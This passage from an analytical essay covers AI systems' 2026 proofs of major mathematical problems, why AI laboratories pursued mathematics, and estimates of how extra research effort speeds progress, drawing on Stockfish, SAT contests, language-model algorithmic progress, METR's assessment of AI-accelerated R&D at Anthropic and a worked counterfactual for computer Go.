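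AI models won gold medals in 2025 with proofs written in ordinary language, which shows that a model does not need to use a proof checker during an Olympiad. Harmonic's formal system reached the same standard that summer, so the features the approaches shared, including strong language models and a great deal of computing power, probably mattered more than Lean did. Checkers became more important in 2026, when AI systems produced proofs too long or too numerous for people to read quickly.

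### Four thousand problems and ten thousand agents

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, another of the Clay Institute's seven Millennium Prize Problems. The equations describe how fluids flow, and mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow can develop infinite speeds. OpenAI proved that it can if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Live Science reported that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours.

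That is 880,000 agent-hours, or 440 years of full-time work. If each agent used $5 of computing an hour, the search cost $4.4 million, more than four times the prize. An agent-hour is not equivalent to an hour of a mathematician's work, and many of the agents probably followed dead ends. But a proof checker makes it easier to divide the work, because one agent can build on another's intermediate result without checking it again. In the idea production function, this would raise λ, the benefit of adding workers at once.

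The 88-hour figure may leave out important human work. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof of a stronger result, which needs no external force.

OpenAI spent much less effort per problem on the collection it released on 6 October. It had given an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI*. The company posted 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 of the problems, about 9 per cent. It withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. About 45 per cent of the manuscripts came with computer-checkable proofs.

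Some of those problems had probably stayed open because few people had tried them, so a little effort was enough to solve them. Neglect is a poor explanation for why the Unique Games Conjecture stayed open until OpenAI's model proved it in a paper released the same day. The conjecture implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on it for years, said that the proof uses a completely new construction.

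On 23 November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s about two ways of combining the numbers in a square table. For a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For a table with 20 rows, each is a sum of about 2.4 billion billion products. A shortcut gives the determinant in a few thousand steps, and the new proofs show that no comparable shortcut exists for the permanent as tables grow. The same-day releases suggest that the milestone depended on models becoming this capable. They are weaker evidence that the companies found their proofs at the same time, because a company can hold back a result until a rival publishes.

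### The Riemann hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann proposed the Riemann hypothesis in 1859. It states where a certain function equals zero, which determines how far the number of primes up to a given size can differ from mathematicians' estimates. On 20 November 2026, Alpöge published a proof developed over about six weeks with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) describes a proof of about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files. The communities behind Lean and its mathematical library verified it the next day, confirming that Alpöge had stated the right theorem and added no unproven assumptions. Several independent programs also checked the reasoning.

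Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* estimates that this is more Lean code than people had ever written. It quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who said in March that such a proof would need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between two areas. Alpöge's account suggests that the proof uses a new connection and at least one new construction.

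Mathematicians had long ago proved a version of the hypothesis for number systems built from polynomials. One proof, by Sergei Stepanov, uses a polynomial with repeated zeros at the points to be counted. A polynomial has a limited number of zeros, so if each point counts as ten zeros, there can be at most a tenth as many points. Mathematicians usually detect repeated zeros by differentiating, which has no obvious equivalent for whole numbers.

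*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, by Mowshowitz, quotes Alpöge's account of how he chose to combine two ideas from a simpler setting, one of which was itself new. These ideas led him and Claude to try imitating repeated zeros with a chain of operations called theta lifts. Claude suggested the chain's length, which is √X for counting primes up to X, or 1,000 for primes up to a million. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced" him towards the end.

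The work also built on that of a rival, OpenAI, which had announced a proof of a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, on 6 October. Alpöge's timeline begins with an OpenAI announcement from that day. In the Hindustan Times article *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics* (2026), the Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating said he had never expected to see even the weaker result, and called the full proof "several orders of magnitude more shocking".

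A better model may have mattered more than greater effort. Anthropic had earlier asked Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and it failed but produced a smaller new result about the Riemann zeta function. In the later attempt, Alpöge used an internal version of Claude, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). He also supplied expert guidance, so comparing the two attempts doesn't isolate the effect of the model.

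Forecasters did much worse here than they had on the Olympiad. Tao said the proof might take until 2050 just 35 days before it appeared, and the Metaculus forecast was still 2035 a week before. Superforecasters, people with strong prediction records, gave a 10 per cent chance that anyone would solve another of the Clay problems by the end of 2026. The laboratories' interest in mathematics was public by then, so these forecasters had less excuse than those of 2021 for missing the effort. They mostly overestimated how hard the problem would be for an AI system.

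### Why the laboratories paid

In Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?*, OpenAI researcher Wei called mathematics a good proving ground because people can more easily agree on whether a proof is correct than on whether a poem is good. He hoped that general methods for solving hard problems would also work outside mathematics. His colleague Sheryl Hsu said that everything they did for the Olympiad also had to help build better models for users.

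Developers also pursued mathematics for prestige. Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities?* (2025) assumed before the 2025 contest that developers were weighing their chances of "pride and glory", much as IBM had sought publicity from chess. Anthropic announced the Riemann proof the day after its first public share sale, which raised $81 billion, so investors bought those shares before the news was public. Associated Press' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* reports that Alpöge had made the discovery the previous Sunday and asked the chief executive about announcing it. The publicity may attract customers and staff.

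All three motives count as demand under the definition used here, which includes prestige. A laboratory that wants a reliable test of reasoning creates demand for mathematical ability, even if it develops that ability itself. The hope that mathematical ability will transfer to paid work reflects demand less directly, because the customers want programming or office work and may have no use for proofs.

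However, this demand does not explain the timing. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis would have made its author famous in any decade since 1859, and the Clay Institute has offered a cash prize for one since 2000. Mathematicians had already written hundreds of papers and books about its consequences. The laboratories began to spend heavily on mathematics once their models were good enough to make success plausible, much as IBM had with chess.

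Progress in mathematics still depended on money spent for other purposes. Customers for coding agents and other services pay for much of the computing power, which benefits mathematics as it did Kalamang translation. The work specific to mathematics was cheap by comparison. In July 2025 the trader Alex Gerko gave $10 million, half to Lean's developers and half to a new initiative to expand Lean's mathematical library. That was a large donation for formal mathematics, but it was less than OpenAI's computing commitment for 2026 averages every two hours.

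The fast progress in mathematics therefore makes it less likely that AI became good at programming early simply because programming sold well. AI can improve quickly at a task with few paying customers if its answers can be checked automatically and the laboratories want progress on it. It is harder to separate the effects of these two advantages, because the laboratories chose mathematics partly for its automatic checks.

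### Work that a computer cannot mark

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (November 2026) describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think its effects will come more slowly because people and organisations take longer to change.

Two events that month support their view that the gap is large. The Riemann proof appeared, and leading models failed Epoch AI's ordinary office tasks. Understanding AI wrote that models might solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding.

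It is less clear that the gap is growing. Scores on the Remote Labor Index, which relies on human reviewers, have risen steeply, which suggests that AI is also improving fast at work that can't be checked automatically. There is no common scale for comparing that rise with the step from winning an Olympiad medal to settling the Riemann hypothesis.

Yudkowsky drew a more alarming conclusion from the proof. He expects the same methods to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including making better AI. His view is compatible with AI performing much better on verifiable tasks than on open-ended ones. He disagrees with Kapoor and colleagues partly over how much important work can be reliably tested, and how much depends on judgements that only people can make and that take them a long time.

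Mathematics includes both kinds of work. Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University, told the Associated Press that he still did not understand the Riemann proof after a computer had verified it, and Alpöge admits he does not yet understand all of it either. Researchers are trying to turn the 17 million lines into an explanation that specialists can follow, but Lean cannot check whether they have succeeded.

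## How much progress extra effort buys: the measurements

Nobody can rerun the history of computer Go with ten times as many programmers, so researchers have looked for a general relation between effort and progress by comparing many problems or by following one program for years. In the idea production function, λ measures how much extra effort speeds up progress. Published estimates of λ range from about 0.1, where ten times the effort makes progress 1.3 times as fast, to above 1, where it makes progress more than ten times as fast.

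### Six areas of algorithms

Grace's 2013 survey covered logic problems, games, factoring large numbers, physics simulations, operations research and machine learning. Grace collected contest results and published records, and tried to separate the effect of faster computers from that of better software. Gains from software were roughly 50 to 100 per cent as large as gains from hardware. For example, if faster chips brought ten doublings of performance, better programs brought another five to ten.

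Hardware therefore accounted for half to two-thirds of the progress. Most people working on these problems had no influence over chips, so a larger field could have sped up only the rest, unless researchers built their own machines as the Deep Blue team did.

We can't infer from the survey how much more progress a larger field would have made, because Grace found effort harder to measure than results. Even when one person wrote a chess program, it was unclear how much time they spent on it and how many of the ideas came from other programmers. The choice of problems may also make software progress look faster than it is, since people like to report on algorithms that are improving quickly.

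Grace's most detailed data come from contests for programs that solve Boolean satisfiability (SAT) problems. A SAT problem is a list of conditions, such as "A or B is true" and "A and C are not both true", and the program has to find out whether they can all hold at once. Many problems, some from industry and others written by hand, appeared in two contests in a row, so Grace could compare each problem's initial solving time with how much faster the best program solved it two years later.

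| Best time in the earlier contest | Reduction in solving time per year |
|---|---|
| Under 1 second | 9% |
| 1 to 100 seconds | 14% |
| Over 100 seconds | 24% |

Progress was faster on the harder problems. This may be because they started with more room for improvement. If so, progress on them will slow as they get easier, which is the effect β describes in the idea production function.

Randomly generated problems gave a less consistent result. Among the easier examples of each type, those that had taken longest again improved most, and those that had taken less than a second mostly got slower. The harder examples showed no such pattern. Luck may explain some of this, because each contest used new random problems. A type that happened to produce very easy examples in one contest would probably look harder in the next.

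The comparison also includes only problems that some program solved in both contests. Before 2015, no program had beaten a Go professional without a handicap, and the SAT data are little help in estimating how long such unsolved problems take.

### What doubling the effort does

Estimating λ and β separately requires a long record of both effort and progress. The best record Erdil and colleagues found was for Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers test proposed changes on a shared network of computers. The researchers measured effort by the number of tests completed each day and progress by gains in the program's efficiency. They counted a new version that is 99 Elo points stronger as twice as efficient, because it could play as well as the old one with half the computation.

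From 255 measurements between 2013 and 2024, they estimated λ at 0.39 and β at 0.48. These values have simple interpretations:

- Doubling the effort makes the program improve 31 per cent faster, because 2^0.39 is about 1.31. Ten times the effort makes it improve about 2.5 times as fast.
- Each time the program becomes twice as efficient, the same effort improves it 28 per cent more slowly.

If Stockfish's developers permanently doubled their testing, the program would at first improve 31 per cent faster, but they would also use up the easier ideas sooner. By the time the program was 77 per cent more efficient, which takes about a year at Stockfish's average pace, it would be improving only as fast as it did before the increase. To keep the faster pace, the developers would have to keep increasing their effort.

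Applying these values to researchers is a stretch, because a programmer with twice as many computers can run twice as many tests without having twice as many ideas. People may also contribute more computing time when the program is improving quickly, in which case progress would be causing effort. Erdil and colleagues looked for an outside event that changed the amount of testing for reasons unrelated to progress, which would have settled the direction of causation, but found no suitable one. They describe their evidence that testing affected progress at all as statistically significant but weak.

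The evidence for the whole American economy is even weaker. Between 1948 and 2014, the number of researchers and the level of productivity both rose so steadily that it is almost impossible to separate λ from β. The 66 yearly observations contain about as much information for this as three would. The best estimate of λ was 1.33, but it was too imprecise to rule out zero, which would mean that extra researchers made no difference.

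Erdil and colleagues also made estimates for four other kinds of software, measuring effort by the number of people who had published papers on each subject. The table gives the middle estimate and, in brackets, the range that should contain the true value nine times out of ten. The last column shows how many doublings of efficiency each doubling of effort brings in the long run.

| Field | λ | λ/β |
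|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.4 (0.3 to 6.0) | 1.4 (0.8 to 2.4) |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.5 (0.3 to 6.7) | 1.6 (0.5 to 3.7) |
| SAT problems | 2.1 (0.4 to 11.3) | 3.5 (1.3 to 6.9) |
| Linear programming | 1.3 (0.2 to 5.8) | 1.1 (0.2 to 3.1) |

A λ of 2.1 would mean that doubling the number of researchers made progress more than four times as fast. That is hard to believe, and the data give it little support. Each estimate starts from the assumption that λ is probably between 0.08 and 12.7, adds a single average rate of improvement, and ends up close to the initial assumption. The ratio in the last column is better established, though it too depends on whether paper authors are the right people to count.

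Older studies of countries and industries generally found lower values. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) lists estimates of λ from 0.10 to 0.85, many of them based on patents. *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation could affect the economy, uses 0.4 for software when calculating β but 0.14 when calculating θ. Ten times the effort would make progress 2.5 times as fast if λ is 0.4 and 1.4 times as fast if it is 0.14.

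### Asking AI researchers

The research group AI Impacts took another approach in 2023, surveying 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. It asked them to estimate how much less AI would have advanced over the past decade with only half as much of one input: researchers' effort, the fall in the price of computing, work on training data, funding, or progress in algorithms.

Such an answer gives a rough value of λ. If half as many researchers would have made 30 per cent less progress, λ is about 0.5. Halving the effort would mean 24 per cent less progress at Stockfish's λ of 0.39, and 50 per cent less at a λ of 1. The conversion is only approximate over a whole decade, because a smaller field would have used up fewer of the easy ideas.

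The survey's main weakness is that its answers describe a hypothetical decade that nobody has observed. Researchers may also overrate how much researchers contribute to progress. An analyst can't add up the answers for different inputs, because halving the funding would also have left fewer people and less computing.

### Better methods that need large computers

Studies of language models usually divide progress between compute and algorithms. "Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" (2024) used more than 200 test results for models published between 2012 and 2023. It estimated that better methods halve the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, though the halving time could be anywhere from five to 14 months. The estimate came from a formula that predicted each model's performance from its size, training data and date. The paper credited any improvement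 that size and data did not explain to better algorithms. It attributed 60 to 95 per cent of recent gains in performance to greater compute.

This division assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in a small model as in a large one. Erdil and colleagues had warned that it might not, and in 2025 Hans Gundlach and colleagues tested the assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They removed important innovations from small models and measured how much more compute the models needed. The innovations they tested explained less than a 10-fold gain in efficiency, and others from the literature explained less than another 10-fold. Together, these explain a gain of less than 100-fold, compared with an estimated 22,000-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency between 2012 and 2023.

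Most of the missing gain came from replacing the LSTM, an older design that reads text one piece at a time, with the transformer. The transformer's advantage grew with compute. When Gundlach and colleagues allowed for this, they could account for a gain of about 6,900 times. Their weakest step is extrapolating from experiments on models much smaller than the ones that benefited most.

Suppose a new method halves the cost of a $1,000 training run, and its advantage doubles with every tenfold increase in the budget. In a $100 million run, each dollar would then achieve as much as $64 spent on the older method. A university group testing it on small runs might find it mildly useful, while a rich laboratory would regard it as a breakthrough. An analyst who later credited the improvement to algorithms alone would overlook how much the method's advantage depended on the laboratory's budget. Crediting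 the budget alone would also be a mistake, because much of the money would have been wasted on the older method.

This makes λ harder to apply to language models. Extra spending on compute can raise the value of ideas that already exist, and a poorly funded field may seem to lack good ideas because nobody can afford to try them at the scale where they work.

### A sudden increase in effort at Anthropic

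AI systems now do part of the research that improves AI, so a laboratory's effort can grow quickly without new staff. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied this at Anthropic for 11 weeks in 2026. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true rate were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

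The main public evidence is an index that combines the models' scores on many tests. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's rough estimate that AI use accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

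This resembles the test proposed at the start, in which effort on a problem suddenly rises. Anthropic's researchers were still trying to improve the same kind of model, but with far more help. If AI accounts for 80 per cent of a 1.9-fold acceleration, then AI alone sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Calculating λ also requires knowing how much AI increased the company's effort, and estimates of that increase differ widely.

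| Evidence | Increase in effort | Implied λ |
|---|---|---|
| Staff members' own estimates | 12-fold | 0.22 |
| Lower limit inferred from the amount of code | 2-fold | 0.78 |

METR regarded the staff estimates as very weak evidence. They came from informal polls that employees answered quickly, and a person who finishes their own tasks 12 times as fast may still have to wait for experiments or colleagues. The lower figure comes from METR researcher Kwa (2026), who started from Anthropic's report that its contributors were adding eight times as much code a day as in 2021–24. If the code was as good as before, standard economic models implied that coding agents had more than doubled each researcher's output. Others at METR disagreed with Kwa's assumptions.

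Stockfish's λ of 0.39 falls between the two values and would imply that AI had increased Anthropic's effort about fourfold. But hiring more researchers might achieve less than these figures suggest, because two people can duplicate each other's experiments in a way that one person working twice as fast would not.

It is also unclear whether more effort was the only change. METR thought other causes probably played a large role in late 2025. New methods had produced an acceleration of similar size before. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90 per cent increase in the industry's rate of progress to April 2024, around the time laboratories turned to reinforcement learning and reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering.

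The apparent acceleration also depends on the measure used. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as other models on three measures, but it found no acceleration on a fourth. METR warned that Anthropic's index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement. It also warned that progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow.

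Outsiders cannot resolve these doubts, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI) quotes METR's list of what it saw, which includes staff numbers, training compute and the past efficiency of the company's algorithms. A proper estimate of λ and β would require these figures. The redactions to METR's full report of about 100 pages also covered the analysis of possible bottlenecks, although METR could say that it had seen no evidence of a major one in the next 12 months.

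Anthropic said it made the redactions to avoid helping other developers speed up. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* adds that METR's team had some disagreements. An acceleration is likely, since the whole confidence interval lies well above 1, but the explanation of its causes depends largely on METR's judgement.

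### Do markets give warning of an advance?

The studies above take effort as given and leave out the demand that pays for it. M'Hamdi and Jeong's work on electronic components, published in October 2026, comes closer to testing the effect of demand. If commercial activity determined when a technology advances, changes in the market should help predict the next advance.

M'Hamdi and Jeong used catalogue records of 1.74 million components. For each capability, such as the speed of a memory chip, they tried to predict whether the best products would improve by at least 26 per cent in a given year. Their simpler model used only the capability's history, including when it last advanced. A larger model added 20 facts about the market, such as the number of new products and each manufacturer's share of them.

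The extra facts made the forecasts worse in 15 of the 19 years tested. On average, adding them made the model about four percentage points less likely to rank a capability that was about to advance above one that was not. The larger model's forecasts were also overconfident. When the predicted chance of an advance was between 20 and 30 per cent, an advance followed only 11 per cent of the time.

When advances came, an average of 79 per cent of the improvement made over three years came in the first year. The method somewhat exaggerates this concentration, because it records the best level reached so far, which stays flat until a new product beats it.

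This is evidence against an easy way of predicting milestones from markets, but only weak evidence against demand as a cause. The catalogues contain no prices or sales, so a component that every manufacturer wants looks the same as one that nobody buys. The larger model also had to estimate the effects of 20 additional facts from fewer than 300 advances. And a capability enters the data only when a company puts it on sale, so demand may already have influenced the dates the models were built to predict.

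### A worked estimate for Go

Suppose ten times as much effort had gone into computer Go starting in the spring of 1997, around the time of Deep Blue's victory and 19 years before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. How much earlier would AlphaGo's win have come?

Grace attributes about half of the progress in Go to hardware, which extra Go programmers would not have improved. If hardware and software each contributed half a unit of progress a year, the programs needed 19 units in all. With ten times the effort, yearly progress would have been

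0.5 + 0.5 × 10^λ.

At Stockfish's λ of 0.39, this comes to 1.73 units a year. The 19 units would then have taken 11 years instead of 19, and the win would have come in 2008.

That calculation assumes that ideas never get harder to find. We can account for their getting harder by using Stockfish's β of 0.48. We also assume that the actual effort in Go was constant, and that hardware and software each doubled the programs' efficiency every two years on average. The larger field then uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the win comes only four years early, in 2012.

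| Value of λ | Where it comes from | Years earlier if ideas stay equally easy | Years earlier if they get harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Lowest of the older estimates | 2 | 1 |
| 0.23 | Stockfish, two standard errors below | 5 | 2 |
| 0.39 | Stockfish, best estimate | 8 | 4 |
| 0.55 | Stockfish, two standard errors above | 11 | 5 |
| 0.85 | Highest of the older estimates | 14 | 8 |

The estimates range from one to 14 years. The longest would put the win in 2002, when training a program like AlphaGo would have taken many years on equipment of the same price. The most plausible figure is about four years, with a range of one to eight. This fits the earlier conclusion that such a program was not realistic before 2012 or 2013, given what people then knew about deep networks.

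AlphaGo provides a check on this λ. DeepMind increased the effort going into Go about fourfold for 18 months. At Stockfish's λ of 0.39, that would have made software progress 1.7 times as fast and gained about half a year, but AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol four to seven years ahead of the trend. Either most of the gain came from deep learning, or a single well-organised team wasted much less effort than this λ implies.
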